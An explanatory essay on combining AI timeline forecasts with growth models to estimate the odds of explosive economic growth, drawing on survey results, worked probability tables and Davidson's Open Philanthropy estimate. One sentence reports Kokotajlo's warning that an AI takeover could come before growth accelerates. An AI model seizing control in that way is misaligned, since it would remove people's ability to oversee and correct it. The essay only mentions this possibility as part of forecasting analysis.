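# From AI timelines to the odds of explosive economic growth

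## What is being forecast, and why combine two forecasts?

People who forecast the future of artificial intelligence usually forecast the year in which a machine will first be able to do nearly all the work that humans can do. Such a machine is commonly called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Economists who study the consequences tend to assume that AGI exists and work out how fast the economy would then grow. To get the odds that world output will grow at some extraordinary rate before 2050 or 2100, one has to combine the two forecasts, and the answer depends heavily on exactly what each is a forecast of.

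### Output, growth and the 30 percent threshold

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services an economy produces in a year. Real GDP is GDP with the effect of rising prices removed, so it goes up only when people produce more or better goods and services. Gross world product (GWP) is the same measure for the whole world. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, points out that GWP also equals the number of people multiplied by their average income, so it can double without anyone getting richer if the population doubles.

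Real GWP has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900 and still does. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts world growth at 3.5 percent for 2025 and expects 3.1 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027, as Khaleej Times reported in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). For the United States, the IMF expects 2.3 percent in both 2026 and 2027.

Because growth compounds, an economy that grows at an annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, or a little over 23 years at 3 percent and 2.6 years at 30 percent. Over ten years, an economy becomes about a third larger at 3 percent growth and nearly fourteen times as large at 30 percent. Davidson illustrates a tenfold speedup with two historical examples. Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes, which would have taken seven years at ten times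 the speed. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983 for about $10,000, and by 2021 some 3.5 billion people used smartphones. At ten times the speed, that change would have taken about four years.

Davidson, and much of the literature after him, uses "explosive growth" to mean growth of at least 30 percent in a year. The figure goes back to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. In 2016 Karnofsky, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser complained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most readers took this to mean something far smaller. Their colleague Ajeya Cotra then defined it as AI that drives growth in gross world product (GWP) of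 20 to 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the present rate, and Davidson adopted the upper end of that range.

Past growth gives some reason to think in factors of ten. In the data behind Davidson's full report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), world growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900, so the next tenfold increase would bring it to 30 percent. But the early figures are very uncertain, and the 30 percent threshold is still a convention, since growth of 20 percent a year would be almost as strange.

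Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, require real GWP to exceed 130 percent of its highest value in any earlier year, so that recovery from a disaster doesn't count as explosive growth. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 75, recovering to 100 the next year would be 33 percent growth, but nobody would be better off than before the disaster.

### Timelines, and the several meanings of AGI

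An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AGI first exists. Cotra's much-cited draft report for Open Philanthropy gave about a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2050 and about 80 percent by 2100. That leaves about 30 percent for the second half of the century and about 20 percent for later dates or never. The median is the date with half the probability on either side, here about 2050. Other percentiles work the same way. The 80th percentile is about 2100, because about 80 percent of the probability lies at or before that date.

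The mean is the average of all outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A timeline that gives "never" some probability has no mean date, which is one reason forecasters quote medians. Growth forecasts have both a mean and a median, and the two can differ widely. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the economy grows by 3 percent next year and a 10 percent chance that it grows by 30 percent. The median is 3 percent and the mean is 5.7 percent. If the unlikely outcome were 100 percent growth instead, the mean would rise to 12.7 percent and the median would stay at 3 percent.

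Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive use very different definitions of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists eight in current use. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that perform "most economically valuable work" at or above human level, but doesn't specify which work qualifies or how much of it counts as "most". Dan Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems on tests they adapted from human psychology, with the abilities of a well-educated adult as the standard; GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57. Forecasting platforms need questions that a referee can settle, so they use a fixed list of achievements. Sarma and colleagues suspect that this narrowing makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys.

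The wording of a survey question alone can move a forecast by decades. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, meaning every occupation. The two dates are 69 years apart even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Anyone who uses "the expert timeline" in a growth calculation has to choose between them, and the choice could easily matter more than anything in the growth model.

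The definition of transformative AI already includes growth. If Cotra's 50 percent is the chance of AI that drives growth of 20 to 30 percent a year by 2050, then multiplying it by the chance that AI leads to such growth counts the same doubt twice. Kokotajlo quotes a fuller, less circular version of her definition in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. It defines transformative AI as software that would speed up world growth tenfold if people used it wherever that was profitable. Under this definition, transformative AI could exist while the world economy still grew at 3 percent a year, if regulators kept the software out of most workplaces.

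Under the other definitions, the date alone implies nothing about growth. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it begins to have measurable effects on the economy. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after manufacturers first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster than wiring (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so that lag may be a poor guide to the lag for AI. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

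People who assume the same AI capabilities also disagree about growth. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a published debate, Tamay Besiroglu gave a 65 percent chance of explosive growth once AI automates the vast majority of human tasks, while the economist Matt Clancy gave 10 to 20 percent. A better timeline forecast would not close that gap. Kokotajlo also warns that an AI takeover might come before GDP growth accelerates at all, so steady growth would not prove that AGI was far away.

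### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

Suppose a commuter thinks there is a 20 percent chance of snow tomorrow. If it snows, she gives her train a 60 percent chance of being late; if it doesn't, 5 percent. Those two figures are conditional forecasts, since each takes the weather as given. Her unconditional forecast weighs both cases by their probabilities:

0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.16

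She needs the 16 percent to decide when to leave the house. The logic is the same when AGI replaces snow and explosive growth replaces the late train, and the hard part is finding the numbers.

Many of the published numbers are conditional, but people tend to leave out the condition when they repeat them. In *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, 174 forecasters give a 58 percent chance of growth of at least 30 percent in any of the fifteen years after human-level AI. This figure assumes that the AI has already arrived, so it is not an estimate of the overall chance of explosive growth. An older copy of Barnett's question, with 165 forecasters, shows that the median and mean can differ in practice. The median is 57 percent and the mean is 51.7 percent, as one would expect if a minority had entered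 very low figures.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and other groups for both kinds of forecast. They told respondents that the scenarios in the conditional questions described what AI could do but did not specify how widely it was adopted. Respondents therefore had to judge how regulation, social norms and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing firms might slow adoption. If the scenarios had specified that firms were already using the AI, the same person could reasonably forecast much higher growth.

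### Four targets that look alike

Even two unconditional forecasts of growth may not be comparable. Official forecasters mostly predict growth in a named year, as the IMF does for 2027. Karger and colleagues asked for average growth over five-year periods, while Barnett's question is about the fastest year in a period. Some models predict the first year in which growth exceeds a threshold. David Roodman fitted one such model to about 12,000 years of data on world output. Its median for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, and its 10th and 90th percentiles are 2034 and 2065.

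Asking whether growth in the fastest year up to 2100 reaches 30 percent is the same as asking whether the first year of such growth comes by 2100, so a probability distribution over that first year gives the odds for any deadline. Requiring explosive growth in a particular year, such as 2050, is stricter, because the growth must have started by then and not stopped. Besiroglu's definition in the Asterisk debate is stricter still about duration, since he requires the fast growth to last at least a decade.

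Forecasts can also count from different starting points. Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* uses a threshold of 25 percent and counts from the arrival of AGI. The community's central answer is about four years after AGI, but its range begins about two years before, so the forecasters allow for the possibility that growth takes off without AGI.

Averages cause the most confusion. Four years of 3 percent growth and one of 30 percent average 7.9 percent, which a reader could mistake for a strong boom with no explosive growth. The problem can be much worse over a century. Davidson discusses a survey in which every expert thought it at least 90 percent likely that growth of GDP per person would average less than 5 percent a year to 2100. He takes this as evidence that they thought explosive growth very unlikely, though he notes that they weren't asked about it directly.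 But seventy years at 2 percent followed by five at 30 percent average only about 3.7 percent, so an expert could in principle have expected explosive growth in the 2090s and still given that answer. Davidson is probably right that few did.

It also matters whether a forecast is about one country or the whole world. If the United States produced a quarter of world output and grew by 30 percent in a year while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent, GWP would rise by just under 10 percent, so explosive growth in the United States would not mean a year of explosive growth for the world.

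A bet made in August 2026 shows how precisely people have to define such a forecast before they can put money on it. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other win if that never happens. Measuring from the earlier peak excludes rebounds, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's definition, and another clause counts only humans as persons, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population. The stakes are $60,000 against $240,000, so both sides break even if the probability of such growth is 20 percent. That probability is unconditional, but it can't be used as the odds of a year of 30 percent growth worldwide, because the bet covers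 one country, measures output per person and uses half the usual threshold.

### Who wants the unconditional number

Open Philanthropy wanted the forecast to help it choose between causes. The larger and sooner AI's effect on society, the stronger the case for spending on its risks rather than on something else. Cotra's probabilities looked high for such an extraordinary claim, and economic evidence might have refuted them. Good grounds to expect 3 percent growth until 2100 would have ruled out transformative AI, as she defined it, by that date. Davidson found no such grounds and estimated at least a 10 percent chance of explosive growth by 2100.

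Budget offices have to publish a baseline for tax revenue and debt decades ahead, and that baseline cannot be conditional on whether AGI arrives. Karger and colleagues give 1.7 percent as the typical long-run growth forecast for the United States among government agencies and private forecasters. The median forecast in their survey was 2.5 percent, which over thirty years would produce an economy about 27 percent larger than growth of 1.7 percent would. The buyer of a thirty-year bond also has to settle on one price that covers every case, because the payments are the same whether or not AGI arrives.

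The unconditional number is less useful for choosing a policy. Sarma and colleagues observe that an official who knows an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still knows little about whether a given course of action would change that. They want forecasters to tie their questions to the decisions being considered. A funder choosing between causes can begin with the unconditional odds, because it first has to know how much is at stake.

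## How is a timeline turned into odds of explosive growth?

The commuter who weighed snow against no snow was using the law of total probability. It applies to any set of cases that exclude one another and together cover everything that could happen. The chance of an event E is the sum, over all the cases, of the chance of each case times the chance of E in that case:

P(E) = P(case 1) × P(E | case 1) + P(case 2) × P(E | case 2) + …

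The vertical bar means "given". To get the odds of explosive growth by some horizon H, such as 2050, treat each possible arrival year of AGI as a case. Two more things then have to happen within each case. Explosive growth has to follow AGI at some point, and it has to start before the horizon, which depends on the ramp-up lag, the time between the arrival of AGI and the first year of explosive growth. In full:

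P(explosive growth by H) = Σ [ P(AGI arrives in year t) × P(explosive growth ever follows | t) × P(lag ≤ H − t | t) ] + P(explosive growth by H with no AGI before it)

The sum runs over every year t up to H. The first factor comes from an AI timeline, and the second and third have to come from growth models or forecasters' judgement.

People tend to leave out the last term, though it needn't be zero. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models how a given path of AI capabilities would affect GDP between 2026 and 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, which is well short of AGI, and GDP grows by 15 percent a year. The scenario is an illustration, and its growth rate is only half the explosive threshold, but it suggests that very fast growth could begin before any machine meets a strict definition of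 AGI. The Metaculus forecasters whose range for the lag begins below zero have such cases in mind, and the last term should include them.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2026–35, 20 percent in 2036–50, 40 percent in 2051–2100 and 20 percent later or never, with the chance spread evenly within each period. Suppose also that explosive growth follows AGI half the time, after a lag that is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 15 years. For now, the example excludes explosive growth without AGI.

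| AGI arrives | Chance | Growth follows | Lag fits by end of 2050 | Adds to 2050 odds | Lag fits by end of 2100 | Adds to 2100 odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–35 | 20% | 50% | 100% | 10 points | 100% | 10 points |
| 2036–50 | 20% | 50% | 50% | 5 points | 100% | 10 points |
| 2051–2100 | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0 points | 85% | 17 points |
| Later or never | 20% | 50% | 0% | 0 points | 0% | 0 points |
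| **Total** | **100%** | | | **15%** | | **37%** |

If AGI arrives by the end of 2035, at least fifteen years remain before the end of 2050, so even the longest lag fits. If it arrives between 2036 and 2050, the time left ranges from fifteen years to none, and the lag fits half the time on average. For the 2100 horizon, the lag always fits if AGI arrives in the first 35 years of the period from 2051 to 2100, and fits half the time on average if it arrives in the final fifteen. Across the whole period, the lag therefore fits (35 + 7.5) / 50, or 85 percent, of the time.

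Halving the 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 gives a 20 percent chance of explosive growth by then, which is a third too high because it includes cases where the boom comes after 2050, such as when AGI arrives in 2049 and the boom in 2058. For 2100, the same method gives 40 percent instead of 37, so the error matters little.

The length of the lag also matters much more for the nearer horizon. If the lag could be anything from 0 to 30 years, the odds for 2050 would fall from 15 to about 9 percent, while the odds for 2100 would fall only from 37 to 34 percent. Pricing a bond that matures in 2050 therefore requires a more precise estimate of the lag than estimating the odds for 2100 does.

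The chance of explosive growth without AGI is simple to add to the estimate if it is small. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of explosive growth by 2100 if AGI has not arrived by then. The probability that AGI has not arrived is 20 percent, so this adds one percentage point and brings the total to 38 percent.

The odds also change as time passes. If 2035 ends without AGI, the first row of the table drops out and the remaining 80 percent is scaled up to 100. The odds of explosive growth by 2050 then fall from 15 to about 6 percent, but the odds by 2100 fall only to 34 percent. A decade without AGI would therefore be much stronger evidence against explosive growth by 2050 than by 2100.

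### Current timelines as inputs

The arrival probabilities in the example are close to those that experts gave in a recent survey. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the answers of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, industry professionals, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts gave a 25 percent chance that it arrives in 2039 or earlier, 50 percent for 2050 or earlier and 75 percent for 2065 or earlier.

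The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI comes this century, which they gave an 80 percent chance. Each of their conditional figures therefore has to be multiplied by 0.8 before it goes into the formula, which gives 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. These figures put the overall median in the late 2050s. This is approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. With the lag and the one-half chance of growth from the example, the experts' timeline gives about 13 percent for explosive growth by 2050 and 38 percent by 2100. The superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance of AGI this century, with a conditional median of 2047.

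The definition behind these dates requires a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. But the system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, and it needn't do any physical work. A firm would have little reason to replace an ordinary clerk with a system five times as expensive. A growth forecast based on these dates should therefore account for the time it takes for costs to fall and robots to improve, either with a longer lag or with lower odds that explosive growth follows.

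The experts forecast whether more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, not whether AGI would exist. When the Forecasting Research Institute introduced the panel, commenters objected that an earlier question of this kind did not give a direct probability of the event, and the institute revised its report in response. The gap between AGI arriving and the panel agreeing that it has may be only a few years, because a machine that outperforms nearly all professionals would be hard to overlook, but experts could well argue about the last few occupations for some time.

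There is also some evidence that the panel underestimated the pace of progress. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimates the longest software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert forecast that this length would reach 3.4 hours at 80 percent success by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for one model. One benchmark can't settle a forecast for 2050, but this result gives some reason to move the early part of the distribution closer to the present.

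AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), by Katja Grace and colleagues, had 2,778 respondents. The group collected answers for its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers surveyed expected a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The new date for automating every occupation is 2098, still 56 years later than the date for tasks.

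This difference greatly changes the formula's result. Suppose explosive growth follows AGI half the time, and within fifteen years when it does. A 50 percent chance of AGI by 2042 then means at least a 25 percent chance of explosive growth by 2057, while a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2098 means less than a 25 percent chance of explosive growth by 2098. The same researchers gave both dates, and according to Portfolio, the people who ran the survey do not know why the dates are so far apart.

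The sample has limits too. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues, received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The answers were about 21 months old when they appeared, a long time in a field where answers to the same question had moved by twelve years between 2022 and 2023.

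A smooth timeline from such a survey depends partly on the analyst's choices. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst fits a continuous distribution to each person's three points and then combines the distributions. Beyond a respondent's last point, the shape of the fitted curve determines how much probability falls in, say, the 2090s. The method of combining also matters, because the mean and the median of the same answers can differ widely. Sarma and colleagues report that framing the question differently can also shift the estimates by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

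The shortest of these timelines comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

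These forecasts have moved quickly. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an earlier milestone, the "automated coder", from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. As late as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, gave the superhuman researcher only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The main cause of the November change was METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, but its range for the overall speedup was wide, and it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

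The November forecast is also conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown, though the forecasters argue for an industry-wide pause. The condition can be removed by applying the law of total probability again. For example, if the chance of white-collar automation before 2028 is 50 percent without a slowdown and 10 percent with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 40 percent, the unconditional probability is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 34 percent.

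### When the date and the growth depend on each other

The example used the same 50% chance of explosive growth for every arrival date. But the chance and the date are connected, partly because both depend on how AGI is defined. A stricter definition means a later arrival date, but a machine that meets it can do more of the economy's work, so explosive growth is more likely once it exists.

Suppose AGI, loosely defined, has a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2050 and a 30 percent chance of leading to explosive growth. Under a strict definition, the chances are 25 percent and 70 percent. Leaving the lag aside, the products are 18 and 17.5 percent, so the choice of definition hardly matters if both numbers use the same one. But combining the timeline from a survey that uses the loose definition with the growth odds from a model of full automation gives 60 percent times 70 percent, or 42 percent.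 The opposite mismatch gives 7.5 percent. It is easy to mix definitions this way because economists often model the automation of all labour, while the best-known timelines are for something less.

The arrival date may also be evidence of what happens next. An early AGI would suggest that AI research was easier than most people thought, so further improvements, including better robots, might come quickly too. But there would also be fewer chips and power stations to run it on, and laws and firms would be less ready for it. A later AGI could spread through an economy that had been adapting to weaker systems for decades. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

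In the example, the overall chance that growth follows an arrival this century can stay at 50 percent while varying with the date. If it is 70 percent for arrivals by 2035, 50 percent for 2036–50 and 40 percent after that, the odds of explosive growth by 2050 rise from 15 to 19 percent. If it is 30, 50 and 60 percent for the same periods, they fall from 15 to 11 percent. The odds for 2100 stay between 36 and 38 percent either way, because most of the arrivals count by then, whether the early or the late ones are more likely to lead to growth.

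People who give higher odds of AGI also tend to give higher odds that explosive growth would follow, so multiplying the survey averages for the two questions gives too low a figure. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80 percent chance of AGI and an 80 percent chance that explosive growth follows, and another gives 20 percent for each. The average answer to each question is 50 percent, and multiplying the averages gives 25 percent. But the forecasters' own unconditional odds of explosive growth are 64 and 4 percent, which average 34 percent. Getting the right average therefore requires multiplying each person's answers before averaging, or asking for the unconditional odds directly.

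In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such disagreements by comparing American adults with the staff of Anthropic, which published the study. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of American workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong. So the groups disagreed about how capable AI would become but largely agreed on how a given capability would affect jobs.

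That finding supports treating the timeline as the main source of disagreement, at least about unemployment. It may not carry over to growth, because Besiroglu and Clancy disagreed widely about growth even though they assumed the same AI. Sacher and colleagues also found a gap in how much time people say AI already saves them. Among American adults who use AI at work, 26 percent said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59 percent of Anthropic staff. Some of this gap probably reflects the kind of work they do, since much of an AI company's work is programming.

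When several inputs depend on one another, adding up rows in a table becomes awkward, so forecasters usually use Monte Carlo sampling. A computer simulates one possible future at a time. It might first draw how difficult AI research is, then an AI arrival date that depends on the difficulty, then whether explosive growth follows, and finally a lag that depends on both the difficulty and the date. It records the first year of explosive growth, if there is one, and starts again. After 100,000 runs, the estimated probability of explosive growth by 2050 is the share of runs in which it begins by then. Because later draws depend on earlier ones, a run in which research is easy can have both an early arrival date and a short lag, and nobody has to work out the combined probability by hand.

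The random error is small. If the true answer is 15 percent, 10,000 runs will typically miss it by about 0.4 percentage points, and 100,000 runs by about 0.1. Wrong assumptions can cause much larger errors, which extra runs do not correct. For example, if the programmer draws the date and the lag separately, a million runs will very precisely reproduce the answer that assumes the two are independent, whether or not they are.

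Sampling also makes it easy to account for new evidence, by discarding the runs that don't fit it. In November, Lifland and colleagues worked out from METR's figures that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. They kept the simulated runs with that speedup in November 2026, and the median arrival of the superhuman researcher among those runs was February 2027. They then also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026. This made the median date later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over six months is slower than in most of the runs that reach 1.7.

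But hardly any of the original runs had fitted the evidence. Even the most aggressive version of their model, less than three months old, had put the probability of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November below 4 percent. The filtered forecast rests on those few runs, which may have reached the right speedup for the wrong reasons. The forecasters accept that something in the model was wrong but have not settled on an explanation. Simpler extrapolations of recent trends, made without the full model, mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. That agreement is somewhat reassuring, although several of the extrapolations use the same companies' reports about their own productivity.

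### Long chains of conditional probabilities

The formula multiplies three probabilities for each arrival year. Splitting these further, into a separate probability for each thing that has to go right, can produce a very low number even when every estimate looks reasonable.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten probabilities. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10 to 45 percent. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean AI that is deployed at scale by 2043 and does most human work, including physical work, for under $25 an hour.

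They gave a 60 percent chance that someone invents the necessary algorithms and a 40 percent chance that AI systems then learn faster than humans. They gave a 16 percent chance that running costs fall below $25 an hour, a 60 percent chance that cheap and capable robots exist, and a 46 percent chance that chip and power production grows enough. The other five numbers are the chances of avoiding derailment by regulation (70 percent), delays caused by AI (90 percent), war (70 percent), pandemics (90 percent) and a severe depression (95 percent). Each probability is conditional on the steps before it, and their product is 0.4 percent.

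The 16 percent lowers the total the most. It is based on an estimate that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. The authors thought it 80 percent likely that AGI would need within a factor of 10,000 of that much computation, more or less. They judged computer hardware to be about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain, and expected it to improve by no more than a factor of about 100 in fifteen years. AGI would therefore be too expensive in most of the range, and affordable only where it needed much less computation than a brain.

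Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves raise the objection that a framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps at 80 percent each give 11 percent, and ten at 90 percent give 35 percent, so a modest bias in every step can change the answer threefold. Critics of such chains describe a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which forecasters list many stages, fail to imagine how different the world would be if the earlier ones had succeeded, and overlook ways around a stage that fails.

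The authors reply that they checked for both errors. They chose general steps that don't depend on a particular kind of algorithm, and they say their conditional figures differ from their unconditional ones. In a world on its way to AGI, they expect companies to build chip factories and power plants far faster than today, and they expect a higher risk of war and regulation.

That answers part of the objection, but some links are hard to judge in isolation. The cost of running AGI and the number of chips it requires both depend on how much computation it needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that manufacturing would be easy if AGI needed little computation and nearly impossible if it needed a very large amount. If the running cost has fallen below $25 an hour, AGI probably needs little computation, so the chance of making enough chips should be well above what it would be otherwise. It is hard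 to tell by intuition whether 46 percent allows enough for this. A simulation that drew the required computation once and used it for both steps would show whether it does.

A chain of yes-or-no steps also makes dates hard to track. If cheap AGI existed by 2030, a war that delayed its spread by five years would still leave time before 2043, but if it arrived in 2041, a delay of two or three years would be enough to miss the deadline. A single probability for "no derailment by war" averages over all such cases, whereas a simulation with dates calculates the time remaining in each run, as the formula does with the ramp-up lag.

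The same problem can arise on the growth side. Someone might split "explosive growth follows" into five requirements, such as permissive laws and enough energy, robots, raw materials and demand. If they give each an 80 percent chance and multiply, they get 33 percent. That may be too low, because a country with permissive laws would probably also build power stations faster, and an economy short of one material might find a substitute.

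Still, correcting the arithmetic would not bring the ten-step estimate close to the newest forecasts. Even if one keeps only the steps for inventing the algorithms and for fast learning, and ignores cost, robots, factories and wars, the estimate is 24 percent by 2043. Lifland and colleagues give 35 to 65 percent for the automation of all white-collar work before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Three years of rapid progress in AI separate the two forecasts, and most of the remaining difference comes from disagreement about how hard the software is to develop.

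## How did Open Philanthropy reach "at least 10 percent"?

Tom Davidson's 2021 estimate for Open Philanthropy multiplies two probabilities, whereas Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied ten. Davidson saw a more than 30 percent chance that human-level AI would arrive early enough for growth to reach 30 percent a year by 2100. If AI arrived in time, he gave explosive growth a chance of more than one third, which makes the overall probability more than 10 percent. He also saw at least a 25 percent chance that by 2100 the world economy would double only about every fifty years, or grow by about 1.4 percent a year, less than half the present rate.

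"At least 10 percent" is a lower limit because he multiplied two lower limits. His central estimates were about 25 percent for explosive growth and about 40 percent for the slowdown. In the full report, he put explosive growth at about 30 percent.

### The calculation behind the central estimate

In an appendix to the full report, Davidson works out that 30 percent probability. He starts with a "virtual worker", an AI that can do any task a top human worker could do remotely. He thinks virtual workers would probably soon produce the robots that explosive growth also requires. In the growth models he studied, growth can take a few decades to reach 30 percent a year even after machines can do every job, because people first have to build enough machines to add much to the human workforce. He therefore sets a deadline of 2080 for the virtual worker, though he suspects that growth would take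 off within years.

He gives a 45 percent chance of meeting that deadline. If the virtual worker arrives in time, he thinks it 80 percent likely that such AI has a strong tendency to cause explosive growth, and 25 percent likely that some unforeseen bottleneck prevents it all the same. The odds of explosive growth, given the AI, are therefore 0.80 × 0.75, or 60 percent. Multiplying out all the branches of his argument gives this table:

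| What happens | Chance | Growth of output per person |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual worker by 2080, no bottleneck | 0.45 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 27% | Over 30% a year |
| Virtual worker by 2080, late bottleneck | 0.45 × 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 7% | Between 5% and 30% |
| Virtual worker by 2080, early bottleneck | 0.45 × 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 2% | Below 5% |
| Virtual worker by 2080, no tendency to explosive growth | 0.45 × 0.20 = 9% | Half near recent rates, half below 1.5% |
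| No virtual worker, explosive growth anyway | 0.55 × 0.02 = 1% | Over 30% a year |
| No virtual worker, no explosive growth | 0.55 × 0.98 = 54% | 35% of this near recent rates, 65% below 1.5% |

Davidson gave explosive growth a total probability of 28 percent, which he rounded to 30. He gave growth below 1.5 percent a probability of about 40 percent, and growth near recent rates about 25 percent. That left only 7 or 8 percent for a lasting speedup to growth between 5 and 30 percent, so he thought a moderate boom much less likely than either an explosion or a slowdown.

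The appendix has a stricter target than the rest of the report, because output per person has to grow by more than 30 percent a year for more than ten years. On the same assumptions, the probability of a single year of such growth in world output should be somewhat higher than 28 percent.

Davidson warns that the numbers are "not at all robust" and that on another day he might have said 15 percent or 60 percent. Splitting the question into steps also lowered his answer. If he had judged the chance of explosive growth given the AI in one step, he would have picked about 75 percent instead of 60, and the total would have been about 35 percent.

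### Two timelines that disagree

The 45 percent for 2080 is a weighted average of three forecasts. Ajeya Cotra's report has a weight of 70 percent. A 2017 survey of AI researchers and Davidson's own earlier forecast have 15 percent each. He takes 50 percent from Cotra's approach, 45 percent from the survey and 15 percent from his own forecast:

0.70 × 50 + 0.15 × 45 + 0.15 × 15 = 44 percent

According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, Cotra treated computing power as the main bottleneck. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, using the human brain and biological evolution as guides. She then estimated when someone could afford that much, given falling hardware prices, better algorithms and larger budgets. Hadshar describes the result as the probability that the necessary computation is attainable in a given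 year. Besides the 80 percent chance by 2100, Cotra's distribution has a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, according to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on her report.

Davidson's earlier forecast leaves out everything AI researchers have achieved. Its central estimate, according to Open Philanthropy's summary, is about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2100, with a range from 5 to 35 percent. The method treats the search for AGI as a series of trials, all of which have failed so far. Davidson uses past research projects and inventions to estimate the first trial's chance of success, then lowers that chance after each failure.

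A simplified version shows roughly where the 20 percent comes from. Suppose research began in 1956, each year counts as one trial, and the first year had a 1 in 300 chance of success. After n failures, the chance for the next year is 1/(300 + n). By the end of 2020 there had been 65 failures, and the chance of at least one success in the following 80 years is

80 / (300 + 65 + 80 − 1) = 18 percent

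The same formula gives 4 percent by 2036, while Davidson's central estimate for that date is 8 percent. Epoch AI notes that he used three definitions of a trial. Two of them count research effort and computing power instead of years. Both were growing fast, so many of the trials fall in the next few decades.

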